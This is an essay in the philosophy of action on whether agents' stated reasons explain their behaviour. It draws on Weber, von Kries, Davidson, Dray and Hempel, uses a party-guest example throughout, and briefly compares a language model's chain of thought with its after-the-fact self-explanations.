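# Whether agents' self-reported reasons can count as explanations of their behaviour

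## What does someone claim when they give a reason for what they did?

A self-reported reason is whatever an agent gives as its reason for something it did, is doing or is about to do. Most everyday explanations of human conduct rest on such reports. When a host asks a guest why she left, or a judge asks a defendant why he signed, each normally accepts the answer as an explanation unless something seems wrong. Philosophers and social scientists have argued for over a century about when a report explains the behaviour and when it only makes the behaviour look sensible. The question now also applies to AI systems that produce text, because they give reasons for their outputs too.

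A guest leaves a party at nine. When the host asks the next day why she left so early, she says she wanted to reach a shop before it closed. The shop did close at half past nine, and she had nothing at home for breakfast. But she had also spent half an hour listening to a man describe his kitchen renovation, and she was bored. The case comes from *Explaining Irrational Actions* (Summers, 2017), with some details added. In Summers's version, one speaker explains her departure by the shop, and another suspects that the real reason was the boring conversation, which the guest is too nice to admit to anyone, "or maybe even to herself".

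### Three kinds of reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates three senses of "reason" by the question each answers. A normative reason is a consideration that in fact counts in favour of an action, so it answers the question of whether there was any reason to leave. The empty fridge and the closing time counted in favour of going at nine. The host would mind, which counted against it, and whether she ought to have gone depends on how these considerations weigh against each other. All of this holds even if she thought about none of them.

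A motivating reason is the consideration, good or bad, that the agent acted on. If the guest looked at her watch, thought of the shop's closing time and got up because of that, the closing time was her motivating reason. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why she left, including facts she never considered. Perhaps she had slept badly, and after a good night's sleep she would have found the man in the kitchen funny.

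These kinds of reason differ most clearly when the agent is mistaken. The encyclopedia's example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so the normative reason he thinks he has does not exist. Even if she were unfaithful, that would hardly be a reason to kill her. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, and the fact that he believed in it explains the killing. Something similar would happen at the party if the shop had switched to all-night opening without the guest's knowledge. The closing time would then have given her no reason to leave, but it would still have been her motivating reason, and the fact that she believed the shop was about to shut would explain why she left.

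Philosophers disagree over whether a falsehood can be someone's reason for acting. Peter Unger argued in 1975 that it is inconsistent to say that a man's reason was that a shop was about to close and then add that the shop was staying open. Some writers therefore call such reasons merely apparent, while others accept false reasons because people can reason from false premises. The choice makes little difference to judging the guest's report, because on either view the issue is whether she acted on the thought that the shop was closing.

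Boredom can explain her leaving in two ways. If she thought "this is not going to improve" and got up because of that, the dullness of the conversation was a motivating reason, alongside the shop or instead of it. If boredom only made her restless, so that she kept glancing at the door without knowing why, it explains why she left, but she did not act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes Othello's jealousy, which is a state he is in, from the underlying thought of infidelity, which he acts on.

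So the guest's answer is a claim about her motivating reason. Usually it is also meant to show the host that leaving was reasonable. The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that when someone acts for a reason there was, from the agent's own point of view, "something to be said for the action". Stating the reason tells others what that was. But a reason can justify an action without explaining it. In the encyclopedia's example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The tax will also reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it. If she cites obesity, her justification is sound but her explanation is false. The quality of a stated reason is therefore poor evidence that the agent acted on it.

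### How the report can fail

The guest's answer can go wrong in four ways. First, it may be a lie. She may know that she left to get away from the kitchen renovation, and mention the shop to spare the host's feelings.

A person may sincerely give a reason she did not have. Suppose she didn't think of the shop until she walked past it on her way home, but by the next day she remembers having set out for it and gives that as her reason for going out. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a sincere but ill-grounded account without realising that it is ill-grounded.

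She may also have had the reason but not acted on it. At nine o'clock she knew that the shop was closing and thought this an excellent reason to leave, but she got out of the chair because of the man and his worktops. This is probably the hardest of the four failures to detect, even for her, because everything she would find on looking back (the thought of the shop, her approval of it, the departure right afterwards) is there whether the report is right or wrong. The encyclopedia gives a similar example, in which someone has two reasons to hoover early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but may act on only one of them. Davidson concluded from such cases that reasons must be causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* summarises his argument as being that we have many reasons for acting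 as we did, but only one of them is the reason we acted.

Finally, the shop may have been only part of what moved her, just as the person with the vacuum cleaner may be acting on both considerations at once. In that case, nothing she said is false. Every report of a reason leaves something out. Summers points out that when he says he went to the store to buy peanut butter, he picks out one factor among thousands and does not deny that hunger, hormones and his nervous system also played a part. An omission is a fault only if the question was about the missing factor.

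### Why this rather than that

Someone who asks "Why did you leave the party?" almost always wants only some of the causes. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton argues that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?". The alternative, which he calls the foil, often goes unspoken. In his example of a famine in India, a drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, but not why it struck India rather than other countries with the same drought. The Indian government's failure to stock enough food may explain that. Lipton's working rule is that explaining a contrast requires a cause that is present in the case that happened and has no counterpart in the foil. He concedes that the rule is too simple, partly because some contrasts do not offer two actual cases to compare, but it works well enough for the party example.

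The host may mean "Why did you leave at nine rather than at midnight?" A shop that shuts at half past nine is a good answer to that. The host may instead mean "Why did you leave when your sister stayed?" If the sister also needed breakfast and knew the closing time, the shop doesn't explain the difference, because that reason applied to both of them. The man with the kitchen does explain it, provided he had cornered only the one who left. Or the host may mean "Why did you leave rather than join the people in the garden?" The shop is a strong answer to that, but one dull companion is a weak one, since going to the garden would have ended the boredom.

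A true answer can miss the question. The bank robber Willie Sutton, asked why he robbed banks, replied that that was where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed at all. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg begin with this story and test how listeners work out which alternative a why-question leaves unspoken. They recruited 200 people in the United States, split them into four groups and gave each group the same fifteen short scenes. The first group decided what questions such as "Why did Sally open the window?" meant: why Sally instead of Frank, why open it instead of leaving it shut, or why the window instead of the air conditioning. The other three groups judged, respectively, what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, and what could have happened instead. Judgements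 of what could have happened instead matched the first group's choices best, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next.

The participants chose among three options, and the fifteen scenes were variations on only five, so the study doesn't show which contrasts people would think of on their own. Still, it suggests that a listener infers from the outcome what else might have happened. The guest who answers "the shop" has guessed which alternatives her host has in mind. If she guesses wrong, her answer may be true but tell the host nothing new.

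### Taking the reason away

The simplest way to check a stated reason is to ask whether the person would have acted the same way without it. Would she have left if the shop had been open all night? This check applies an old idea about causes, which the philosopher David Lewis developed into a theory in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that a cause makes a difference to what happens, and that in the basic case one event depends causally on another if it would not have occurred had the other not occurred. Courts ask much the same question in the "but-for" test, which Bavli (2018), in *Counterfactual Causation*, describes as asking whether the plaintiff would have suffered the harm without the defendant's act.

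To apply the test to the guest, we keep everything the same up to nine o'clock, including the bad night's sleep and the man with the kitchen, but change the shop's closing time. She must also know about the change, because she would still have left if the shop were open all night and she didn't know it. We then ask whether she still leaves at nine, specifying the hour because everybody leaves a party eventually. If she stays, the closing time made a difference and her report passes. If she leaves anyway, that counts against her report. Often there will be no definite answer, and for such cases Lewis offered a looser version, on which it is enough that the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. That version seems to suit people better, since their actions are seldom certain.

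Neither result settles the matter. If she would have gone anyway, the shop may have had nothing to do with it, or it may have got her up at nine when boredom would otherwise have done so a minute later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a standard example of such a back-up cause, in which two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing her pull the trigger, holds his fire. The first assassin killed the dictator, even though he would have died without her. Bavli reports a common belief that the but-for test also fails when several forces contribute to a harm and each would have been enough alone.

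Lewis's theory can handle the assassins by tracing the steps that lead to the death. The bullet's flight depends on the first assassin's having aimed, and the death depends on the bullet, because by the time it is in flight the second assassin has already held back. No such chain leads from the second assassin to the death. Applying this to the guest means asking what happened between the thought and the front door: whether she checked the time, asked anyone the quickest way to the shop, and then went there.

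Now suppose she would have stayed if the shop had closed later. Her departure then depended on the closing time, but that may not have been her reason for leaving. Perhaps the friend who drove her needed the shop, and she left because her lift was leaving. In that case, "I wanted to reach the shop" would be untrue.

Another difficulty is that the evening happened only once. Lipton remarks that the ideal experiment would compare an instance with itself, with and without the effect, but that since nobody can observe this, people look for a very similar case. For the guest, that might be an earlier party on a night when the shop stayed open late, or another guest with the same errand and better company.

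### Before, during and after

How much weight her stated reason deserves also depends on when she gives it. At a quarter to nine she might say to her neighbour on the sofa, "I ought to go, the shop shuts at half past." She is still deliberating, and she is reporting a consideration that seems to her to favour leaving. She cannot be reporting what moved her to leave, because nothing has moved her to leave yet. She may stay after all, or go for some other reason. But saying it aloud may help cause her to leave, if only because she has now announced it.

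When a guest says at the door that she is off to the shop, she seems best placed to know why she is leaving. Wiland (2015), in *Reasons for action*, notes that someone who acts for a reason typically knows that reason in a distinctively first-personal way. The host cannot know it in that way, having only her behaviour to go on. "Typically" leaves room for exceptions, such as a guest who is leaving because she is bored but cannot admit it even to herself.

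The answer she gives the next day relies on memory, and by then she has had time to consider how it will sound. Lying is possible at any point, but some errors can only arise at this later stage. For example, the guest who first thought of the shop on the way home could not have cited it at the door.

The same difference in timing separates two kinds of text that a language model writes. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It writes one small piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Its chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Because that text is already in the input when the model produces the answer, it can affect the answer, much as the guest's remark at a quarter to nine can affect her leaving, though it may not in a given case. A self-explanation is an account of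 the answer that the model gives afterwards, usually because a user has asked for one. Like the guest's reply to her host, it comes too late to have influenced what it describes. This comparison concerns only the order of events, and leaves open whether a model has anything like the guest's first-personal knowledge of why she left. An experimenter can also restart a model from the same point with one thing changed in the input and see whether the answer changes, which nobody can do with the guest.

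## How did Max Weber connect understanding an action with explaining its causes?

A host who accepts "I wanted to reach the shop" finds the action understandable, because people with nothing for breakfast do go to shops, and also believes that this wish is why the guest left. Many nineteenth-century German scholars assigned these two tasks, understanding an action and finding its cause, to different sciences. The philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey wrote in 1894 that we explain nature but understand mental life. On this view, a physicist looks for causes and general laws, while a historian tries to grasp what an action meant to the person who did it. *Max Weber's Methodology* (Ringer, 1997) describes a tradition whose members related historical actions to the agents' intentions and beliefs instead of looking for causes. Some of them saw understanding as an intuitive leap into another mind, and Ringer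 objects that nobody can communicate or check such a leap.

Max Weber (1864–1920), one of the founders of sociology, thought that anyone who studies human conduct has to both understand actions and explain their causes. In *Definition of Sociology*, the opening chapter of his posthumous *Economy and Society* (1921–22), he calls sociology a science that attempts "the interpretive understanding of social action" so as to arrive at a causal explanation of its course and effects. Dilthey had contrasted this kind of understanding, called Verstehen in German, with causal explanation, but Weber made it a step towards causal explanation.

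Weber defines action as behaviour to which the person attaches a subjective meaning, including deliberately doing nothing. A guest who stays in her chair because she thinks leaving would be rude is acting, unlike one who has fallen asleep there. The meaning is what the act meant to her, even if she was mistaken, so Weber is concerned with motivating reasons and leaves normative ones to ethics and law. He adds that the boundary of action is blurred, since much customary behaviour lies between meaningful action and mere reaction.

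### The woodcutter's motive

Someone who watches a man swing an axe at a log can see that he is chopping wood. Weber calls this direct understanding. We also have it when we hear "2 × 2 = 4" and know what it means, or recognise anger in a face. But we may still not know why the man is chopping. He may be earning a wage, stocking up on firewood for himself, enjoying the exercise or working off a fit of rage. If we know which, we have explanatory understanding, which means we can place the act in a wider context of meaning. Similarly, if we know that someone wrote "2 × 2 = 4" because he was balancing a ledger, we know why he wrote it at that moment.

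At the party, the host needs only direct understanding to see that the guest is putting on her coat to go home. Through explanatory understanding, the host also grasps her plan, which is to reach the shop before it closes because she has nothing for breakfast.

Explanatory understanding supplies a motive, which Weber defines as a complex of meaning that seems "to the actor himself or to the observer" an adequate ground for the conduct. The "or" means that an observer can credit the guest with a motive she would not recognise. Weber thought that imagining oneself in another person's place was a great help but not a requirement, and he repeated the saying that "one need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar". An interpretation is therefore a claim about someone that other people can examine and reject.

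### Two standards for an interpretation

Weber applies two standards to interpretations of an action. An interpretation is adequate at the level of meaning when our habitual ways of thinking and feeling lead us to recognise its parts as a typical course of conduct. An empty fridge, a glance at the watch and an early goodbye fit together in this way. An interpretation is causally adequate when experience shows that such conduct will probably occur under similar conditions.

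Weber illustrates this with arithmetic. The solution that is correct by the accepted rules of calculation is adequate at the level of meaning. But to explain what people actually write down, we need to know how likely they are to get the sum right or wrong, allowing for the mistakes they typically make.

Neither standard is enough alone. Suppose someone counts departures at a hundred parties and finds that guests in blue clothes leave earlier than the rest. However exact the figures are, they remain what Weber calls an "incomprehensible statistical probability" until we can see what blue clothes have to do with going home. The story about the shop makes sense, but Weber would give it no causal weight without some evidence that people in the guest's position tend to leave.

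The first standard is also very easy to meet. The boredom story, the shop story and a competent lie all meet it equally well.

### What von Kries contributed

To meet the second standard, Weber needed an idea of causation that did not depend on strict laws, since there is no law that people without bread leave parties at nine. He took it from Johannes von Kries, a physiologist and theorist of probability who had been his colleague at Freiburg and whose ideas had already influenced German lawyers. Weber set it out in a 1906 essay, translated in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*. He admitted to being almost embarrassed at how far he was "plundering" von Kries. According to *The Causality of Freedom*, von Kries's work on intention in criminal law also shaped Weber's sociology of subjective understanding.

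In the essay, Weber asks how anybody can pick out a cause when every event has infinitely many conditions, each needed for it to happen exactly as it did. Our interests partly determine the choice. A judge considering Caesar's murder wants to know whether the thrust led to the death and what the murderer's attitude was, while a historian wants to know how the death affected Roman politics. Weber says we then take one condition, imagine it changed, and ask what general experience would lead us to expect.

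Weber uses dice to explain the difference between "adequate" and "chance" causation. The way a player shakes the box helps determine which number comes up on a particular throw, but nobody can state a rule that connects ways of shaking with numbers. If the die is loaded, however, one side is more likely to come up however the player shakes. Weber calls causation "adequate" when conditions generally favour a result, as the loaded die does, and "chance" when something produces a result that the general conditions did not favour. A result of chance causation still has causes, but they don't support any expectation about the next case.

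Turner (2005), in *The Continued Relevance of Weber’s Philosophy of Social Science*, states von Kries's idea as a comparison of two probabilities. Let E be the event, C the supposed cause and B a selected set of background conditions. Then C is a cause of E if

P(E given C and B) is greater than P(E given B alone).

The party can illustrate this, with invented numbers. Suppose that on many evenings the same guest has nothing at home for breakfast and knows when the shop closes. The table shows how many evenings in every hundred she leaves at about nine.

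| | Shop open all night | Shop closes at half past nine |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant company | 10 | 60 |
| Dull company | 30 | 75 |

On the actual evening the company was dull and the shop was about to close. The early closing raises her chance of leaving from 30% to 75% when the company is dull, and dull company raises it from 60% to 75% when the shop closes early. Both make her departure more likely, so both are possible causes, but the early closing makes much more difference.

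The host can learn a little more from the table by assuming that an early closing time never keeps the guest at a party she would otherwise have left. Then on 30 of the 75 evenings when she leaves dull company before the shop closes, she would have left even if it had stayed open. On the other 45, or 60 per cent, the closing time made the difference. Under a similar assumption about dull company, the company made the difference on 15 of the 75, or 20 per cent. If she says that she left because of the shop, the closing time probably did make the difference, but the host cannot tell from the table whether it did on this particular evening. Even if it did, she may have left only because the friend who drove her wanted the shop.

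Weber would have thought these figures far too precise. We can throw a loaded die a thousand times under the same conditions, but we can't repeat the guest's evening, and he held that in history the ability to put a number on such chances is "wholly lacking". He thought we can still judge that some conditions favoured a result more than others would have. He also required an adequate cause to do more than raise the probability of a result. In the 1906 essay, adequate conditions lead to the result in the great majority of the circumstances we can imagine alongside them. Dull company with the shop open all night triples the guest's chance of leaving, from 10 to 30 per cent, but she still usually stays. Her boredom therefore passes the test in Turner's formula but isn't an adequate cause in Weber's stronger sense.

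The answer also depends on the background. If the host compares all guests, including those with full fridges, the closing time will hardly matter, but if the host compares only those with hungry children at home, it may matter more than anything else. Weber accepted this, saying that the contrast between adequate and chance causes comes from how we isolate certain conditions in thought, not from the events themselves. Gaaze (2019) argues that logical weaknesses in von Kries's theory carry over into Weber's and can lead to illegitimate causal judgements. The choice of background seems an obvious danger, since someone who wants a particular answer can often find a background that produces it.

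The essay and the later chapter also differ in what Weber wanted to explain. Szántó (2021), in *Max Weber's Way from Social Economics to Sociology*, traces his move from explaining single historical events to explaining types of social action. The guest's departure is a single event, so the essay fits her case better. The chapter is more useful for asking whether people generally leave parties for the reasons they give.

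### The mother who blamed the cook

The 1906 essay includes an example of a self-reported reason. A young mother, tired of her small child's misbehaviour, cuffs the child hard. Her husband hears the howls, comes in and starts to lecture her. She replies that she would not have done it, or not in that way, if a quarrel with the cook had not just upset her, and that he knows she is not usually like that.

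Weber points out that the mother has reasoned just as a historian does. She has imagined what would have happened without the quarrel, and she has appealed to what her husband knows about her ordinary behaviour. She is claiming that the child's misdeeds were not an adequate cause of the blow, because on most days they would have led to something milder. The quarrel with the cook is an explanatory reason, offered partly as an excuse. It is not a motivating reason, because she did not think it counted in favour of hitting a child.

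Weber argues that she needs this reasoning even though she was there and can remember what she did. When she looks back, she turns the experience into an object of thought rather than replaying it, and it acquires connections that she was not aware of at the time. She has access to the "inward aspect" of the act and her husband has to interpret it from outside, but Weber regards this as a difference in how complete their information is. Her husband can therefore check part of her explanation. He may know less than she does about how angry she was, but he has seen her with the child on other days, and if she often hits the child when the kitchen is peaceful, her excuse fails.

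Weber adds that we tend to assume, wrongly, that a complicated person could give us the decisive information about himself if he honestly wished to. He thinks the contrary is often true, but he does not argue for it. Weber invented the mother, so her case only clarifies the logic of her claim and is not evidence of how often people are right about themselves.

### Why a clear interpretation can be false

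In the later chapter, Weber argues that an interpretation, however clear, is by itself only a "peculiarly plausible hypothesis" about the action's cause.

Conscious motives may hide the real ones, even from the person who has them. For example, a guest may be too nice to admit to herself that she was bored.

Actions that look alike may have different motives. Two people might leave a party at nine with the same polite words, one because another hour of wine could damage a friendship with the host, and the other to show the host that their friendship is over. Weber says that in such cases the meanings may be directly opposed although the situations look very similar. An observer who correctly understood one departure may therefore misunderstand the other by assuming it has the same motive.

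Finally, people often have several conflicting motives, and an observer can understand all of them. The guest wants her breakfast, but she also wants to hear the end of a story and to avoid offending anyone. Weber doubts that anybody can usually estimate the strength of such motives in advance, and says that only the outcome is a solid basis for judging it. This seems right where motives conflict, because her departure shows that her motives for leaving prevailed over those for staying. But the outcome does not help us judge the strength of motives that favour the same action, as the shop and the boredom did.

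Weber concludes that even subjectively honest self-analysis has "only a relative value". A sincere guest is not lying, but the guest's answer can still fail in all the other ways. Weber does not say that self-analysis is worthless, and his remarks about the mother suggest why, since she has information that her husband lacks. It is sensible to treat a sincere report as the testimony of a well-placed witness and to look for other evidence.

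Weber's view allows an observer to attribute a motive that the person never consciously had, so a confident observer can attribute almost anything and dismiss every denial as repression. Weber called the hidden motive a borderline case of interpretation. Because nobody has reported such a motive, it surely needs more support than one the person states.

### Checking the hypothesis

Weber thought that an interpretation, like any other hypothesis, has to be compared with what actually happens. Psychologists can do this fairly accurately by experiment, but he believed only a few special cases allow it. For other cases, he describes three checks.

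When the same kind of action occurs on a large scale, researchers can use statistics to test an interpretation of it. Weber's example is Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. If two coins buy the same amount but one contains more silver, a rational person spends the poorer coin and keeps the better one. This reasoning is easy to understand, but Weber insists that it would be worthless as a law of real conduct if the better coins did not disappear from circulation. He considers the matter settled because records show that they do in enough cases.

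When researchers lack statistics, they can compare cases that differ in the motive or factor under investigation but are similar in other respects. The historian Eduard Meyer held that the Greek victory over the Persians at Marathon made Western culture possible, because under Persian rule Greece might have developed a culture dominated by priests and oracles. Greece never came under that rule, so the closest comparison is with places that did. Weber mentions Jerusalem, Egypt and Asia Minor, where one can see how the Persians treated conquered peoples. He considers this comparison useful but unsatisfactory, since none of those places was Greece.

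Often we can only use an "imaginary experiment", in which we think away one motive and work out what would probably have followed. Weber calls this procedure dangerous and uncertain, though he gives rules for it in the essay. It requires the facts of the situation and general knowledge of how people tend to react in such situations. His example is the revolution of March 1848 in Berlin, which broke out after two shots outside the royal castle. Meyer thought that tension in the city was so high that any accident would have started the fighting. If so, the shots are causally unimportant. But if the city would probably have stayed peaceful without them, we should attribute the revolution to the shots.

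When the host asks whether the guest would have left if the shop had been open all night, the host is doing an imaginary experiment. The result is only as reliable as the general knowledge behind it. A host who has watched her leave a dozen parties has independent grounds for a judgement, but one who knows only what she has said about herself will end up using her report to confirm itself.

### Fear on the stock exchange

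Weber thought that we understand people with the most certainty when they choose suitable means to a clear end, because we can follow each step ourselves. He therefore recommended starting with rational action even when the conduct being studied is plainly irrational. The tool for this is the ideal type, a deliberately simplified model that an observer compares with actual conduct. "Ideal" here means that the type exists as an idea, not that it is desirable.

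Weber's example is a panic on the stock exchange. We first work out what the traders would have done without emotion, and then use their emotions to explain the difference. Suppose a bank fails and a trader holds shares in ten companies, two of which kept their money there. A calm trader might sell those two, but this one sells all ten at half price. The first two sales would have happened anyway, so fear is needed to explain the other eight. Without the calm trader as a comparison, we could only say that the real trader was frightened and sold a lot of shares.

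Emotion is only one possible source of such a gap. To explain the war of 1866 between Prussia and Austria, Weber suggests imagining how the two commanders, Moltke and Benedek, would have acted with full knowledge of their own and the enemy's position. A historian can then attribute the differences between this and what they actually did to misinformation, strategic mistakes, bad logic, temperament or aims unrelated to strategy.

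Ringer observes that we inevitably start by attributing our own rationality to people. When their conduct doesn't fit this model, we may have to correct the model for assumptions and ways of reasoning that differ from ours, as well as allow for irrational motives. In the panic, for example, a trader who expects everyone else to sell has a good reason to sell first, even shares in sound companies. Once the model includes that expectation, we may no longer need fear to explain the other eight sales. When conduct doesn't fit the model, the model is missing something, but we need separate evidence that the missing thing is fear, such as orders that the trader tried to cancel an hour later.

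The same method helps with the guest. If the shop was five minutes' walk away, somebody who cared only about breakfast could have stayed until twenty past nine. She left at nine, and the closing time doesn't explain the extra twenty minutes. She may have worried about a queue, misjudged the distance, or wanted to get away from the man.

Weber denied that the method assumes people are mostly rational, and he warned that observers who use it are tempted to find rational motives where there are none. He also recognised non-rational types of action. For Weber, an act done in anger is intelligible as such, and Turner adds that weakness of will is another familiar type. Turner contrasts him with Davidson, who in Turner's reading thinks we cannot understand action without a general standard of rationality.

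The warning applies especially to self-reports. Weber thought that people usually act out of impulse or habit, in a state of "inarticulate half-consciousness" about the meaning of what they do, and that fully conscious action is a marginal case. The sentence "I left because the shop shuts at half past nine" may therefore be much clearer than anything the guest was thinking at the time. Weber lets a sociologist reason as if people had been fully aware of their motives, provided the sociologist keeps track of how far their real conduct differs, a precaution people rarely take when explaining their own actions.

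### Objections from two sides

Theodore Abel, an American sociologist, argued in 1948 that Weber's followers expected too much of understanding. He described a neighbour who got up from his desk, chopped some wood and lit a fire when the weather suddenly turned cold. Abel understood at once that the man felt cold and wanted to get warm. But he had only imagined the effects of cold and of a fire, and linked them by a maxim from his own experience, that people who feel cold look for warmth. None of this was evidence about the neighbour. Abel concluded that understanding can suggest hypotheses, but only experiments and statistics can show how probable they are.

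Weber had already granted most of this when he called an interpretation a hypothesis and asked for it to be checked. Still, Abel underrates what understanding contributes. Suppose guests leave earlier wherever the nearest shop closes early. The guests might want bread, their drivers might want bread, or the street might feel less safe once the shop's lights go out. All three would produce the same figures, so a researcher who wants to distinguish them has to consider what the closing time meant to the people who left. Abel could rightly reply that this only gives us three hypotheses to test. Weber himself said that understanding adds insight but that its results are "more hypothetical and fragmentary" than those of external observation. Researchers can use understanding to work out what to test for, but Abel's objection is sound against anyone who stops there, including a host who believes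 the guest because her story makes sense.

By contrast, the British philosopher Peter Winch argued in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that Weber expected too much of statistics. A person might know exactly how often each word occurs in Chinese and still not understand Chinese, or even realise that it is a language. An anthropologist who mistakes a tribe's magical rites for failed science will not discover the error by counting how often the tribe performs them. According to Winch, someone whose interpretation is wrong needs a better one, and cannot get it by appealing to statistics as a higher authority.

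Winch seems right on this point. Suppose that hosts in a town serve coffee as a polite signal that the evening is over. A foreign visitor notices that guests always leave soon after the coffee and decides that it must upset their stomachs. Observing more parties will strengthen the correlation, but the visitor will keep misunderstanding it until somebody explains the custom. Philip Pettit, in *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science* (2000), finds Winch persuasive on how we understand individuals, but calls his claims about society a mixed bunch, none of them well established.

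But Weber never claimed that statistics could replace understanding, and Winch's remedy does not help explain why the guest left. Everybody at the party understands wanting bread and being bored, so there is no custom to explain or misunderstanding to clear up, yet the host still doesn't know which of the two made her leave. To find out, the host needs evidence of what she did and what she would have done otherwise. Turner counts Winch among the writers who privilege, before any inquiry, descriptions that match the reasons of the agent or the agent's linguistic community. A host who did the same could never discover that an honest guest was wrong about why she left.

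## Must a reason cause an action in order to explain it?

Suppose a guest says she left to go to the shop. If she can be honest and still be wrong about why she left, something other than her honesty must make her answer true. Weber thought that a true answer had to name a cause as well as make sense. On the view now known as causalism, a reason explains an action only if it is one of the action's causes. Non-causalists think the guest's reason can explain her departure without causing it, for example by showing what the point of leaving was.

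### Dray and Hempel on the thing to do

Philosophers of history led much of the early debate. In the 1940s Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, held that historians explain an event as physicists do, by deducing it from earlier conditions and general laws, though the laws are often too familiar to mention. William Dray, in *Laws and Explanation in History*, called this the covering law model and argued that it misses what we usually want to know about an action.

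One of Dray's examples is a blunder by Louis XIV. In the summer of 1688 Louis stopped putting military pressure on Holland, which allowed William of Orange to invade England. The historian G. M. Trevelyan explained that Louis was annoyed with the English king, James II, but had also calculated that an invasion would start a long civil war in England and leave him free to conquer Europe. He was wrong about the civil war, but once we know what he expected, we can see that withdrawing was, from his point of view, "the thing to have done". Dray holds that seeing this explains the action, without any need for a law about how kings behave.

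Dray thought Louis could have acted without going through the calculation in his head, because people often see what to do in a flash. Someone who wants to understand her own action afterwards may have to construct the calculation just as a historian would. Dray also thought the historian must do more than write down the reasons an agent reports, and must be able to follow them and see that they were good reasons, given what the agent believed and wanted. The guest's reason about the shop passes this test easily, but "because it was Tuesday" would fail it until we learned what Tuesdays meant to her.

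Hempel replied that Dray had shown only that the action was appropriate. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) gives the two patterns of explanation in outline. Dray's runs:

1. Agent A was in a situation of kind C.
2. In a situation of kind C, the thing to do is x.
3. Therefore, A did x.

Hempel's version adds a claim about the agent:

1. Agent A was in a situation of kind C.
2. A was a rational agent at the time.
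3. Any rational agent in a situation of kind C will probably do x.
4. Therefore, A did x.

Hempel objected that the second line of Dray's pattern states a norm about what to do, from which we can't infer what anybody did. A guest with an empty fridge who has fallen asleep in her chair has the same reason to go to the shop as a guest who is awake, but she doesn't go. Hempel thought that to explain why the waking guest left, we must add that she was disposed to do what her reasons favoured.

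Hempel was right that Dray's pattern leaves something out, but his own pattern doesn't add enough. The guest was rational at nine o'clock. The closing time made leaving the thing to do, and perhaps half an hour of talk about kitchen renovation did too. Hempel's argument works equally well with either reason, so the host still can't tell which one the guest acted on.

### Why reasons seemed unable to be causes

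Hempel's position was unpopular in the early 1960s, by which time many English-speaking philosophers, influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, thought that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they denied that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" cited Gilbert's decision as a cause of his kneeling. Several of them, including Winch, published in a series of short books that Donald Davidson later dismissed as "small red books". Sandis (2015), in *One Fell Swoop*, argues that Davidson lumped together writers who disagreed on a good deal. They did share a suspicion of anyone who modelled the study of human beings on natural science.

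Some philosophers who denied that reasons are causes argued that a reason tells us what an action was, not what came before it. A. I. Melden described a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. When we learn his reason, we can redescribe raising his arm as signalling and see how it fits the rules of the road. There seems to be only one event here, under two descriptions, whereas a cause and its effect are two events.

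Another is the logical connection argument. Moya (1998), in *Reason and Causation in Davidson's Theory of Action Explanation*, traces it to the orthodox reading of David Hume, on which a cause and its effect must be conceptually independent. But nobody can state the guest's reason in full without mentioning her action, because part of the reason is her belief that leaving at nine would get her to the shop. According to the argument, the reason can't cause the action because it already contains the idea of that action.

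Wittgenstein distinguished how we know our reasons from how we learn about causes. We learn about causes by observing what follows what, but a guest doesn't need to watch herself at a series of parties to find out why she is leaving this one.

### Davidson's paper of 1963

Davidson answered these arguments in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the opening essay of his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On his account, someone who acts for a reason has a pro-attitude, meaning any favourable attitude, towards actions of a certain kind, and believes that her action is of that kind. Davidson calls the two together the primary reason. The guest wanted to buy something for breakfast and believed that she could do so by leaving at nine. People normally mention only one of the two because the other is obvious.

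Pro-attitudes include wants, moral views, social conventions and passing whims. They don't require a judgement that the action is worth doing, since a man might want all his life to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing. Emotions can also indicate a primary reason. In one of Davidson's examples, a man leaves a cocktail party because of claustrophobia. We accept this as his reason because we know that people want to get away from what they fear.

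A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions. Davidson imagines flipping a switch, turning on the light, illuminating the room and, without knowing it, alerting a prowler. He does one thing, which we can describe in four ways. His wish to turn on the light is his reason for flipping the switch, but he has no reason to alert the prowler. Similarly, the guest may have let the host's cat out when she opened the front door, and her wish for bread doesn't explain why she let it out.

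Davidson calls explanations by primary reasons "rationalizations", without the everyday suggestion that someone has made up an excuse. He agrees with Dray that they show what the agent saw in the action. But he points out that an agent can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not for that reason. Dray's account leaves out the idea that the agent acted *because* she had the reason. Davidson then challenges his opponents to say what this "because" means if it isn't causal. If they answer that it is just part of justifying an action, they have to explain what they mean by justifying.

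D'Oro (2019) is a non-causalist, but she illustrates the challenge with an example from her own life in *On an imaginary dialogue between a causalist and an anti-causalist*. She accepted an invitation to a conference in Dublin, a city she had always wanted to visit, on a subject close to her heart. Her partner, who had been left with the school run in Stoke-on-Trent, asked her afterwards whether she had had a nice holiday. He could see that the conference was a good reason to go, but he didn't think it was her reason.

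Davidson answers the earlier arguments by separating events from our descriptions of them. When we call an injury a burn, we redescribe it in terms of its cause, but the heat still caused it. So even if a reason lets us redescribe an action, the reason may still be its cause. Melden's driver may know that he ought to signal, and raise his arm at the right moment, but only to wave to a friend. We can't tell from the rules of the road whether he was signalling or waving.

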